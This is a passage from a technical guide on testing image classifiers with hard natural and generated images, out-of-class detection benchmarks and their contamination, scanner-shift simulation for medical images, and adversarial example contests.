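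Lee and colleagues excluded depictions from the must-act group because they saw no clear point at which a few lines become an elephant. Whether depictions should count depends on the application. A driver-assistance system should not brake for a pedestrian on a poster, but someone searching a museum's collection for elephants wants the paintings too. The classifiers in VisAlign's experiments could not learn which rule applied, because they trained only on photographs of the ten mammals, with no examples of drawings to reject. The people in the survey had more guidance, including an example showing that a bag with a tiger pattern does not count as a tiger. A tester should settle such rules before collecting images and give them to both annotators and developers.

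## How to find or generate clear images that models misread

Clear images that models misread, such as the heron among the reeds, have one right answer that people see easily. Testers get them by searching for photographs that an existing classifier gets wrong, by taking or altering photographs to a plan, or by generating new images. The method affects what a low score means.

### Keeping the photographs that a surrogate gets wrong

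Adversarial filtration starts with a large pool of labelled images and discards those that a surrogate model classifies correctly. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues used it to build two datasets in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). One of them, ImageNet-A, contains hard photographs of ImageNet classes, and they made it in five steps.

1. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so that any confusion between them would be a serious error. Mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier is excusable, but mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is not. They also avoided groups of classes that overlap, such as "sink" and "medicine cabinet".
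2. They downloaded photographs that users had labelled or tagged, mainly from iNaturalist and Flickr.
3. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, on ten crops of each photograph. They removed the photograph if either network classified any crop correctly, or gave the right class more than 15% confidence.
4. They kept at most 15 examples of each confusion, because some, such as Persian cat and lynx, were very common.
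5. Graduate students who had memorised the classes picked out clear, correctly labelled photographs that showed only one class.

Hendrycks and colleagues began with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. Filtering with the surrogate models left 8,925, limiting repeated confusions reduced those to 1,452, and the students chose 80. The finished set has 7,500 images across all classes, and the team estimates that its students could classify about 90% of them.

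Networks that played no part in selecting the photographs also misread most of them. Classifiers usually get at least 90% of ordinary photographs of these 200 classes right. On ImageNet-A, DenseNet-121 and a newly trained ResNet-50 each got about 2% right, and the best of the original results was 28.2%, from the vision transformer DeiT-base. Pre-training ResNet-50 on about ten times as many images raised its accuracy to 11.4%. Training it on four fifths of ImageNet-A left its accuracy on the remaining fifth below 2%, so the errors don't seem to share a simple cause that this network could learn to correct.

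Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and described several recurring causes of error. Networks apply a class too broadly, such as labelling a tricycle "bicycle". They rely heavily on colour and texture, and they confuse an object with its usual surroundings, such as a hummingbird with a hummingbird feeder or a shovel with snow. Classifiers labelled different photographs of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

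An accuracy of 2% on ImageNet-A does not measure how often a classifier fails in ordinary use, since the filter removed the photographs that at least one surrogate model recognized, even partly. For dragonflies, it removed 89% of them.

### ImageNet-O and misplaced confidence

ImageNet-O contains images of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. To build it, Hendrycks and colleagues removed those classes from the larger ImageNet-22K collection. From the rest, they kept images that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of the 1,000 classes with high confidence, then selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. Many resemble one of those classes. For example, ImageNet-O has pictures of *Tyrannosaurus rex*, and ImageNet has a class for triceratops.

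The test mixes these images with ordinary photographs from 200 known classes and ranks them all by the classifier's confidence, lowest first. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) for flagging out-of-class images. Random ranking scores about 16.7%, because 2,000 of the 12,000 images are out-of-class. ResNet-50 scored 16.2% and DeiT-base, again the best, scored 24.8%. Replacing confidence with other rejection scores did not substantially help.

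ImageNet-O was the first out-of-class set collected for ImageNet models, as far as Hendrycks and colleagues knew, and others have followed. ImageNet-O is weak as a general test because its images were selected for one network's misplaced confidence, so a low AUPR partly reflects the selection.

### Why selection exaggerates the surrogate's weakness

Suppose classifiers F and G each misread 100 of the same 1,000 photographs, including 40 that both misread. They are equally accurate, but if a tester keeps only the photographs that F misread, F scores 0% and G scores 60%. Filtering with G instead would reverse the scores.

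*ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) filtered seven existing test sets with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match internet pictures with their captions. It kept an image only if CLIP misread all 324 zoomed and shifted versions of it. CLIP scored 1.9% on the resulting set, while AlexNet, a network from 2012, scored 7.3%, even though CLIP had scored 75.0% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and AlexNet 56.2%.

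Models similar to the surrogate share its errors, so leaving out only the surrogate is not enough. A version of CLIP with a higher input resolution scored 2.0% on ImageNet-Hard, and all 68 models from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation, scored below 16%. EfficientNet-L2, a large network of a different design, scored 39.0%. A tester who wants to rank classifiers should repeat the filtering with surrogates of several designs and check whether the ranking stays the same.

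Filtering also concentrates label errors. Suppose 200 of 10,000 labels are wrong and the surrogate gets 90% of the correctly labelled images right. It disagrees with the label on 980 of the 9,800 correctly labelled images and on nearly all of the 200 mislabelled ones, so about 17% of the images the tester keeps are mislabelled. If the surrogate's accuracy is 98%, it gets only 196 correctly labelled images wrong, and about half of the kept images are mislabelled. Human checking is therefore more important when the surrogate is better.

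Taesiri and colleagues started with 13,925 images that CLIP failed on and removed 295 that were plainly unusable, including an all-black picture labelled "great white shark". They removed another 2,280 after people reviewed doubtful labels, and 370 from pairs of classes that are hard to separate, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". They still estimate that 14.7% of the final 10,980 images have label problems, so a perfect classifier might score only about 85%.

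### Why the sets lose difficulty

| Model | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 0.2% | 36.2% |
| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | 75.8% | 9.6% | 30.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 71.3% | 66.3% |
| ViT-B with a newer training method, 2026 | 82.6% | 21.1% | 40.9% |
| Perception Encoder, largest version, 2025 | 85.4% | 92.6% | 88.2% |

The first three rows are from Taesiri and colleagues. The ViT-B result is from *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), and the last row is from *Perception Encoder* (2025), which describes a large model trained on images with captions. That model scores 92.6% on ImageNet-A, which is higher than the students' estimated 90% and the model's own accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. The comparison with ordinary ImageNet is unfair, though, because ImageNet-A has only 200 classes to choose from.

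A test set built from one network's failures becomes easier for later models if their designs and training data cause them to fail on different images. The first three models in the table are almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet, but their ImageNet-A scores range from 0.2% to 71.3%. Taesiri and colleagues attribute CLIP's advantage to its internet-scale training data, which exposed it to many more poses, styles and shapes. Perception Encoder learned from 5.4 billion captioned images. Such collections may also include some of the test photographs, since many of those came from public websites. ImageNet-A is still not easy for some newer models, such as the 2026 ViT-B.

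Hendrycks and colleagues warn that ImageNet-O becomes trivial for a model trained on ImageNet-22K, which contains the ImageNet-O classes. Researchers now report results on ImageNet-O less consistently than on the other sets. For example, the robustness results for Perception Encoder include ImageNet-A and ObjectNet but not ImageNet-O.

Some of ImageNet-A's original difficulty came from framing. Its objects tend to be small and near the centre of the picture, and enlarging the centre raised ViT-B/32's accuracy from 9.6% to 24.7%. A classifier can therefore score higher by zooming in on the centre, without getting better at recognising unusual objects. Taesiri and colleagues found a similar bias in ObjectNet, whose photographers took tall, narrow pictures on smartphones.

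### Varying the photographs to a plan

In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues collected photographs of objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, so that a classifier couldn't rely on an object appearing in its usual place and position. They didn't use a classifier to select the images. The set has 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes, according to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026). It has no matching training set. Barbu and colleagues note that the photographs are easier than ImageNet's in one respect, because the objects are mostly centred and unobstructed.

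Object recognition systems performed 40–45% worse on *ObjectNet* than on other benchmarks. Its creators wanted to test specific changes, "not to just create images that are difficult for arbitrary reasons" (quoted in TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks*, 2019). A drop on ObjectNet is therefore easier to interpret than a drop on ImageNet-A, and ObjectNet does not favour models that differ from a surrogate.

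*A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) points out that the dataset covers only indoor objects that are movable, widely available and not too large, so it has no images of herons, for example. Most published scores also cover only the 113 classes shared with ImageNet. Perception Encoder's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 79.0% when it had to choose among all 313 ObjectNet classes.

ImageNet-C contains ordinary ImageNet photographs damaged by 15 types of corruption in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital), each at five levels of severity (*RobustART*, 2021). Every photograph therefore has 75 damaged versions with a known label, and a tester can plot how accuracy falls as each type of damage gets worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, found that robustness to corruption, relative to performance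 on clean images, had barely changed between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNets.

Severe corruption can make a clear image unclear, as the blurred and darkened animals in VisAlign showed. The cropping in ImageNet-C is another problem because it sometimes cuts out the main object before the noise is added. When Taesiri and colleagues used ImageNet-C, they rebuilt it from uncropped photographs.

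Success on ImageNet-C does not guarantee success on ImageNet-A. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, training on images with painting textures greatly improves a network's resistance to artificial corruptions, but it raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points.

### Generating hard images from captions

Generating images takes less work than collecting controlled photographs. *ImageNet-D* (2024) uses text prompts to steer Stable Diffusion towards realistic pictures, with varied backgrounds, that vision models misread. *LANCE* (2023) starts from an existing test photograph. A language model edits the photograph's caption, and a diffusion model edits the photograph to match. Comparing the classifier's predictions on the two pictures shows how a particular change affects it.

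*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, November 2026) searches for harder images over several rounds. The "Goldilocks zone" is the range between invisible changes to pixels and wholesale changes, such as turning a photograph into a sketch. For an image labelled "dragonfly", the search works as follows.

1. **Edit the caption.** It starts as "a photo of a dragonfly". The language model GPT-6 Luna proposes ten edits, each of which adds another subject, changes the look of the object or changes the setting. Every edit must keep the word "dragonfly".
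2. **Filter by perplexity.** A second language model, Llama 3.1-8B, measures how predictable each caption's wording is. If a caption has T tokens (words or parts of words), its perplexity is exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ), where pₜ is the probability of token t given those before it. The filter discards captions that score 80 or more, which is like choosing each token from at least 80 equally likely ones.
3. **Generate.** The diffusion model SDXL makes one picture from each remaining caption.
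4. **Check the object.** The object detector OWL-ViT looks for a dragonfly, and the program discards pictures in which it finds none.
5. **Select.** The program runs a surrogate, ResNet-50 in the main experiments, and picks the image with the highest loss, −log p(dragonfly).
6. **Repeat.** The caption of that image becomes the starting point for the next round, with all earlier edits kept.

After three rounds, one caption described a dragonfly perched on a porcelain teacup against a blurred pond, surrounded by tiny orbiting planets. The planets show a weakness of the perplexity filter, which can reject clumsy wording but can't directly check whether a scene could exist.

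Sivakumar and colleagues applied the loop to five sets of photographs: ImageNet, food, cars, scenes and textures. Classification accuracy fell by about 45%. In one analysis, the average accuracy of four ImageNet classifiers was 77.0% after one round, 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three. Accuracy also fell on the sets produced with each of five other surrogates, so the effect does not depend on ResNet-50.

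They also compared the results with earlier sets, using only the classes that each earlier set contains.

| Set | Average accuracy on that set | On third-round Goldilocks images of the same classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 27.1% | 22.6% |
| ImageNet-D | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The Goldilocks images were harder for the tested models in both cases, and people did not have to select them. They took 1.68 minutes of computing time per image for three rounds, compared with 19.35 minutes for a single LANCE edit.

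### How much of the drop is the classifiers' fault?

Pictures from Stable Diffusion can lower accuracy even when they show nothing unusual, so Sivakumar and colleagues tested the generator's effect by generating pictures from the unedited captions. Accuracy fell by no more than 1%, and sometimes rose, so the use of synthetic pictures alone can't explain the low accuracy on pictures from edited captions. But a generator that draws a good dragonfly may still draw a poor one when it also has to fit in planets and a teacup. After one round of edits, average accuracy was 77.0% with SDXL and 61.3% with another generator, PixArt-Σ. By the third round, the gap had shrunk to under three points, with both below 25%.

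Pictures that lack the labelled object are a more serious concern. Seven people examined 699 unfiltered pictures, and the detector's verdict matched theirs on 521. It rejected 99 that showed the object and accepted 79 that did not. Sivakumar and colleagues describe their main figure of 84% as recall in one place and as precision in another. The share of accepted pictures that lacked the labelled object is about 13% if the figure is recall and 16% if it is precision.

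That share alone would explain only part of the drop, but selection could increase the share. About five pictures per photograph passed the checks in the first round. If each independently has a 16% chance of lacking its object, there is a 58% chance that at least one of the five lacks it (1 − 0.84⁵). The surrogate's loss is likely to be high on that picture, and its caption then goes forward to the next round. The check on people's answers would be more convincing if it covered the pictures selected in each round.

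The 9,950 ImageNet photographs led to 178,170 generated images, about 18 per photograph. Three rounds have at most three winners per photograph, so the full set seems to include all the accepted images, not just the winners. If the scores also cover all the accepted images, selection affects them mainly through the captions it carries forward.

Some of the "errors" may also be reasonable answers. Adding another subject lowered accuracy more than changing the object's look or its setting. Adding a hot-air balloon was most often the hardest edit for all six surrogates, and three other models lost 11.9 percentage points of accuracy on those pictures. A picture of a dragonfly and a balloon shows two ImageNet classes, so it is ambiguous, like the sparrow on the handlebars, and a classifier that answers "balloon" has named something that is there. Scoring either answer as correct would show how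 much of the drop remains.

The tested models are also much weaker than the strongest available. They were ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B/16, DINOv2-B, EVA-02-B, a fine-tuned CLIP B/32, and three models that match images to class names without further training: CLIP B/32, OpenCLIP L/14 and SigLIP-B/16. The largest has 304 million parameters. They averaged 27.1% on ImageNet-A, while the largest Perception Encoder, whose image network has 1.9 billion parameters, scored 92.6%. The smallest Perception Encoder scored 62.4%, so size matters even within that family. Goldilocks images were harder than ImageNet-A for the models tested, but may not be for much stronger ones.

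Despite these reservations, the loop has an advantage over a fixed collection because a tester can rerun it with a stronger surrogate when the pictures become too easy.

### Predicting failures on another scanner

A more practical question for hospitals is whether a classifier will still work on images from a different scanner. Searching for the images a classifier handles worst does not answer it. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (May 2026), Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues simulate the expected change in the images without selecting for failure, then check the prediction against real images.

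The generator learns how a scan's appearance depends on the scanner and, for chest X-rays, on the patient's recorded sex. It encodes a scan as a latent code, then decodes that code with a different scanner or recorded sex. If only the scanner changes, the new image should show the patient's anatomy as the other machine would have recorded it. The new image keeps the original diagnosis as its label.

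For chest X-rays, the researchers trained classifiers to detect pneumonia using scans from one manufacturer or patients of one recorded sex. They then measured how much performance changed on generated images and on real images of the other kind, matched for age and pneumonia prevalence. For mammograms, they trained classifiers to grade breast density on images from one scanner and tested them on images from three others. They compared these results with the effects of simple alterations, such as increased contrast or blur.

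| Change | Correlation with the real change in performance | Best simple alteration | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | About 0.47 | 83% |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammogram scanner | 0.69 | Weaker | 96% |

For classifiers moved to Philips X-ray scanners, the generated images predicted the change in average precision to within 0.017 on average, compared with 0.041 for the best simple alteration. For one mammogram scanner, the Senograph 2000D, the average error was 0.031, hardly better than the 0.033 for a change in brightness levels (gamma correction). This was because the test underestimated a large drop.

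The high correlations don't mean that the test can pick the best classifier for a new scanner. In the X-ray scanner experiment, performance fell for the nine classifiers moved to Philips machines and rose for the nine moved the other way. A test that predicted only this difference and ordered the classifiers in each group at random would have an average rank agreement (Kendall's τ) of about 0.53. The reported value was 0.49. For recorded sex it was 0.70, which suggests some ability to rank the classifiers within each group.

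The generator also needs images from the new scanner for training. These images don't need diagnoses, which saves much of the cost, but the method can't be used for a scanner from which nobody has any images. Radiologists did not evaluate the generated scans, which Stammel and colleagues leave to future work. If the generator removed a faint sign of pneumonia, the label would be wrong, and a correct answer from the classifier would be counted as an error.

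### Accuracy alone does not measure graceful failure

Most scores for these tests give no credit for low confidence or for abstaining.

| Test | Usual score | Does it use confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A, ObjectNet, ImageNet-C | Accuracy or error rate | No |
| ImageNet-D, LANCE, Goldilocks | Accuracy | No, although Goldilocks selects images by the surrogate's loss |
| ImageNet-O | AUPR | Yes, but only the order of the confidences |
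| Counterfactual medical tests | Average precision or AUROC | Only the order of the scores for each class |

Two classifiers with 27% accuracy on ImageNet-A could differ greatly in practice, depending on how often they abstain. With the earlier 9-point penalty for errors, a classifier that answered every time would lose 630 points per 100 images (27 − 9 × 73), while one that always abstained would lose nothing.

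All of these sets have labels, so a tester can compute a risk-coverage curve or a calibration measure on any of them, as Shin and Kim do in their comparison of rejection scores. In *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues plotted calibration errors between 30% and 65% for several networks on ImageNet-A, so those networks were usually wrong and far too confident.

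## How to test with images that belong to none of the classes

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ImageNet-O's out-of-class images because they fooled one network. A broader test needs images chosen for their content, regardless of which networks they fool. Most researchers call out-of-class images out-of-distribution (OOD) and the task of rejecting them OOD detection, so many dataset names include "OOD".

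### The procedure and the usual measure

1. List the known classes and decide what each one covers. ImageNet's orangutan class also lists the scientific name of the Bornean species, but a Sumatran orangutan is an orangutan too. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, refuse to treat such an animal as out-of-class, because accepting it would not clearly be a mistake.
2. Collect images outside the classes at several distances. For a classifier of birds, bicycles and boats, these could be black frames and random noise, close-ups of fabric, teapots, and finally bats and motorcycles.
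3. Look at every image and remove any that shows a known class, even in the background. A photograph of a lighthouse may include a boat.
4. Compute the rejection score for valid images, which are new photographs of the known classes, and set the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of them.
5. Apply the same threshold to the out-of-class images and count how many the system accepts.

The share accepted in the last step is the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, or FPR@95, where "positive" means accepted as valid. Suppose the threshold accepts 950 of 1,000 valid images, and the tester has 50 out-of-class images at each of four distances. If the system accepts 1 of the black and noisy frames, 2 of the fabrics, 5 of the teapots and 22 of the bats and motorcycles, the overall rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%. The rate for the bats and motorcycles, which are close relatives of the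 valid classes, is 44%.

The rate also doesn't show what share of rejections are justified. If 100 of 10,000 images in use are out-of-class, this system rejects 85 of them along with 495 valid ones, so about 85% of the rejected images it passes to a person are valid. The rate also doesn't measure whether the classifier labels the accepted images correctly.

Some researchers use the same name for a different quantity. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats the out-of-class images as the positives, so its figure is the share of valid images that a system rejects when it catches 95% of the out-of-class ones.

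### Near and far

Near OOD images resemble the known classes and far OOD images do not, but researchers separate the two in different ways. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, near sets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far sets also look obviously different. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count other small photographs of objects as near, and digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied to divide by meaning, so for ImageNet they call a set near if existing methods do badly on it, which makes near images harder by definition.

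In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) instead measure how far each set lies from the training data in CLIP's feature space, then group the sets with a clustering algorithm. Photographs of house numbers are classed as "mid" for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 but "far" for one trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Whether a dataset is near or far therefore depends on the training data.

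Far images can be hard to reject. Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as all-black and all-white frames, and suggest that a system fails a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images. With a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet, plain confidence accepted none of the black, white or grey frames, while Mahalanobis distance accepted all of them. Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which combines features with logits, each failed several sets on at least 21 of 26 networks, although both did well on photographs with some of those networks. A covered lens or a broken camera can produce such frames, so they belong in any test.

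### Contamination

Testers get the third step of the procedure wrong more often than any other. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the popular out-of-class sets for ImageNet and found known classes in every set. Sometimes the labels overlap, as when a set includes "hayfield" and ImageNet has a class for hay. In other cases the picture happens to contain a known object, such as a plate beside a table knife, or a zebra in a picture labelled "striped".

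The table gives the share of contaminated images they found, excluding unclear cases. The last column, from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), gives the lowest FPR@95 that any of 21 rejection scores achieved on the full sets with EVA-02-L, a strong recent classifier.

| Test set | Images showing an ImageNet class | Lowest FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% | 25.3% |
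| Species (animals, plants, fungi) | 57.0% | 40.2% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% |
| COOD | 38.2% | 13.8% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 11.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% |

A perfect system would accept nearly all the contaminated images, so its measured false positive rate would be close to the middle column. EVA-02-L's rate was lower than that on nine of the eleven sets. With samples of 400, some of the gaps could be due to chance, but the gap for Places is 34 points. The system accepted only 25.3% of that set, so it must have rejected more than half of the images that do show an ImageNet class. Choosing the rejection score with the lowest false positive rate on such a set can therefore favor one that rejects valid images.

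Contamination can also make a better classifier look worse. One supposedly out-of-class photograph shows a flying fox with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges and accepted the image, which counts as an error. The weaker ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey", but its confidence was below the threshold, so it was credited with rejecting the image.

Contamination had hidden part of Mahalanobis distance's advantage over plain confidence. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from the Species sample, a vision transformer's false positive rate fell by 25.6 percentage points with plain confidence and by 33.2 with Mahalanobis distance. On Places, the rate fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively.

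### NINCO and its hardest classes

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a clean set, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image themselves for objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with a classifier's five best guesses displayed beside it as a reminder. They dropped doubtful cases and pictures that did not show the out-of-class object itself, such as photographs of animal tracks.

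Methods rank differently on NINCO than on the older sets. For one pretrained vision transformer, the best of eleven methods changed from ViM to Mahalanobis distance, and a variant, relative Mahalanobis, rose from sixth place to second. On the cleaned samples of the older sets, ViM and Mahalanobis distance tie with an average rate of 22.4% and relative Mahalanobis comes third, which suggests that cleaning accounts for much of the change. It may not be the whole explanation, because NINCO also has different pictures.

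The best system accepted an average of 27.5% of the images in each of NINCO's 64 classes, but the rate varied widely. It accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, usually as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, usually as bagels. Fur seals are hard for people to identify too, but the pictures contain enough information to do it. A similar network trained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection, which has a class for fur seals, identified 92% of them correctly.

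### Out-of-class images inside ImageNet

Some images in ImageNet's own validation set belong to none of its 1,000 classes, because the original labellers made mistakes. Rozumnyi and colleagues built a test from such images, starting with 2,597 validation images that a recent relabelling project, ReImageNet, could not assign to any class. Two annotators judged each image with the help of a language model's description, reverse image search and examples of similar classes, and a third joined to settle disagreements.

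Reviewers confirmed 655 images as out-of-class, found an ImageNet class in 962 and could not decide on the other 980. The earlier project had marked 474 of the images as showing no ImageNet class, but 197 of those (42%) did show one. Even experts who are looking for known classes can miss them, so a clean test set needs more than one check.

On the 655 images, EVA-02-L had a false positive rate of 65.0% with its best rejection score, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. The way the images were selected matters more than the small size of the set, which adds only about 4 points of uncertainty. Every image had already misled ImageNet's human checkers, and more than half show a close relative of the original label's class. ImageNet's training images probably contain similar mistakes, which would teach a network to accept pictures like these. The 65% therefore measures performance on unusually difficult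 cases, not how often a deployed classifier would accept a random out-of-class image.

### What counts as unseen after web-scale training

A network trained only on ImageNet has never had a class for doughnuts. But many current classifiers start from a model pretrained on a much larger collection, so an out-of-class image may show something that appeared thousands of times in the pretraining data.

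Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether such overlap makes the test easier. ImageNet-21K covers 55 of NINCO's 64 classes, so if overlap helps, a network pretrained on it should improve most on those 55. For ConvNeXt-B with plain confidence, pretraining lowered the average false positive rate by 18.3 points on the overlapping classes and 12.7 on the other nine. But with Mahalanobis distance, the rate fell by 14.2 points on the overlapping classes and 28.3 on the other nine. Pretraining seems to help mainly by producing better features in general, although nine classes are few to judge from.

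Testers usually can't list the overlapping classes for models trained on the web. Training on so many images still doesn't make out-of-class images easy to reject. Rozumnyi and colleagues added a simple ImageNet classifier to DINOv3, a model pretrained on about 1.7 billion images. Its best false positive rate on their set was 64.4%, almost the same as EVA-02-L's. They also tested eight vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. When the models were given only the 1,000 ImageNet names, their best false positive rates ranged from 71.8% to 87.0%.

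The rates fell sharply when the models had other names to choose from. Let a(x, t) be a number that grows with the similarity between image x and name t. The rejection score becomes

s(x) = Σ a(x, known names) / [Σ a(x, known names) + Σ a(x, other names)],

and the system rejects an image when s is low. With the correct names of the 522 out-of-class concepts as the other names, the average false positive rate fell from 77.8% to 13.8%, and the best model, SigLIP 2, reached 6.0%. No deployed system would have that list, since it comes from the test's own answers. A list of about 19,600 lookalikes that a language model wrote, 20 for each known class, brought the average down to 58.6%.

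These models can evidently tell a Denison barb, a small striped fish, from an electric ray, which is one of ImageNet's classes. They accept the barb as an electric ray because that is the best label available. For a model trained on the web, then, "out-of-class" means only that the class is missing from the list of permitted answers. A tester can check this, but can rarely be sure that the model never saw the class in training.

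### New meaning and changed appearance

Out-of-class images often differ from the training images both in what they show (semantic shift) and in their source website, camera or style (covariate shift). A method could therefore pass the test by detecting only the covariate shift.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD* to separate the effect of unfamiliar classes from the effect of differences in how images were collected. All its images come from ImageNet-21K, which went through the same collection process as the 1,000 known classes. They removed every class that contains a known class or falls within one. They also removed all living things, because labels such as "herbivore" overlap with many other classes. Then they spent 20 hours picking classes that people can distinguish from the known ones by sight, which excluded violas because they look like violins. The dataset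 has 31,807 images in 637 classes. Because it has no animals, it complements NINCO, which takes more than half of its classes from the Species collection.

Yang and colleagues compared these images with ImageNet-R's drawings, sculptures and other depictions of known classes. They used another network's features to measure distance from ImageNet, then matched groups from the two sets that were similarly far away. In these comparisons, newer rejection methods reacted more strongly to the changed style than to the new classes. In one example, zooming a photograph of an ostrich didn't change the classifier's answer, but two newer methods ranked the picture far lower than before.

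Across nine methods and 13 networks, the newer methods were hardly better than plain confidence at detecting new classes. Yang and colleagues attribute the newer methods' gains on earlier benchmarks to valid images that the classifier gets wrong. Plain confidence tends to reject these images, and the newer methods accept more of them. Accepting them counts as an improvement in a test for new classes, but it does not help a user who then acts on the wrong label.

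### When an unusual image deserves an answer

Jaeger and colleagues favour rejecting images that the classifier would probably get wrong, whether or not those images are unfamiliar. By that standard, rejecting a blurry photograph of a dog is a mistake if the classifier would have named it correctly.

Zhang and colleagues believe a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog, so they test full-spectrum detection, which adds altered pictures of known classes, such as blurred photographs and drawings, to the images that the system should accept. This was a significant challenge for all the methods they tested. They also compared nearly 40 methods on ImageNet in the standard test and found that no method was best on every dataset. However, their near group for ImageNet consists of two datasets, NINCO and SSB-hard, and one of them is contaminated.

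Whether the system should accept the blurry dog depends on its purpose.

| Purpose of rejecting | Blurry dog, named correctly | Blurry dog, named wrongly | Animal of a new class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find new classes to add | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Avoid wrong answers | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Notice that the camera has a fault | Reject | Reject | Accept, if the picture is sharp |

The penalty for errors also matters. Suppose a classifier names 80 of 100 blurry dogs correctly and earns 1 point for each. Its total for answering all 100 is 60 points if each wrong answer loses 1 point, but −100 if each loses 9.

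Li and colleagues use fire and smoke detection as an example in which both kinds of mistake are serious. Fog and steam are out-of-class, and people stop trusting a detector that raises the alarm for them. But a detector that rejected real smoke whenever the lighting was unfamiliar would miss fires. Developers would need to test a detector on fog, steam and smoke in unusual light, and report the three acceptance rates separately, because an average could hide a failure on any of them.

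## How to test against an attacker who may choose any image

A fire detector that handles fog, steam and oddly lit smoke in a fixed test can still fail on a picture that someone designed to fool it. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. The usual kind starts from a photograph that the classifier gets right and adds a small change δ to its colour values. The attacker looks for the change that most increases the training loss, −log p(correct class), subject to a limit:

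|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i.

A common choice for ImageNet is ε = 4/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. People rarely notice changes that small, but they can add up to a large effect on a classifier because a 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values and the attacker chooses the direction of every change. If each change moves the gap between two logits by 0.0001 in the same direction, together they move it by about 15.

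Adversarial training, which trains a network on such images, reduces the damage but does not remove it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for four strong ImageNet classifiers trained this way. A standard set of attacks with ε = 4/255 reduced the weakest classifier's accuracy from 71.0% to 42.2% and the strongest classifier's from 79.7% to 62.3%.

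### Why Brown and colleagues dropped the limit

With the limit on pixel changes, the tester doesn't have to ask people what the altered picture shows, because a change that small should leave the label correct. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, call this a stand-in for the truth, and it can fail in two ways. People have changed what a picture shows while staying within a pixel limit, and a rotated photograph of a bicycle goes far beyond the limit but still shows a bicycle.

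Brown and colleagues dropped the limit on how much an attacker may change an image because real attackers have no reason to obey it, and because resisting small pixel changes does not protect a classifier against small rotations. They also calculated that the images within the limit are a tiny share of all possible images. This is a less persuasive reason, since nearly all possible images are noise, which would not be allowed in their contest.

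### The rules of the bird-or-bicycle contest

Without a pixel limit, people have to judge every attack. Brown and colleagues proposed a contest that would work as follows.

1. Defenders publish the code and weights of a classifier that can answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain.
2. The classifier has to prove itself on a private set of clean photographs, so that it can't win by always abstaining.
3. Attackers study the classifier and submit up to 10 images per team per day. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, suggest photographing birds, rendering them in 3D, editing pictures or generating new ones.
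4. At least three people judge each image. It counts only if all of them are certain that it shows one class and certain that it does not show the other.
5. One confident error on a valid image defeats the classifier. The first to survive 90 days wins half of the prize money.

The proposal states the second rule in three different ways. In one place the classifier needs 80% accuracy on the clean photographs, in another it may abstain on at most 20% of them, and in a third it needs "perfect accuracy on 80%" of them. A classifier that answered every clean photograph and got 20% of them wrong would satisfy the first two versions but fail the third. The third version is closest to how the organisers scored the warm-up.

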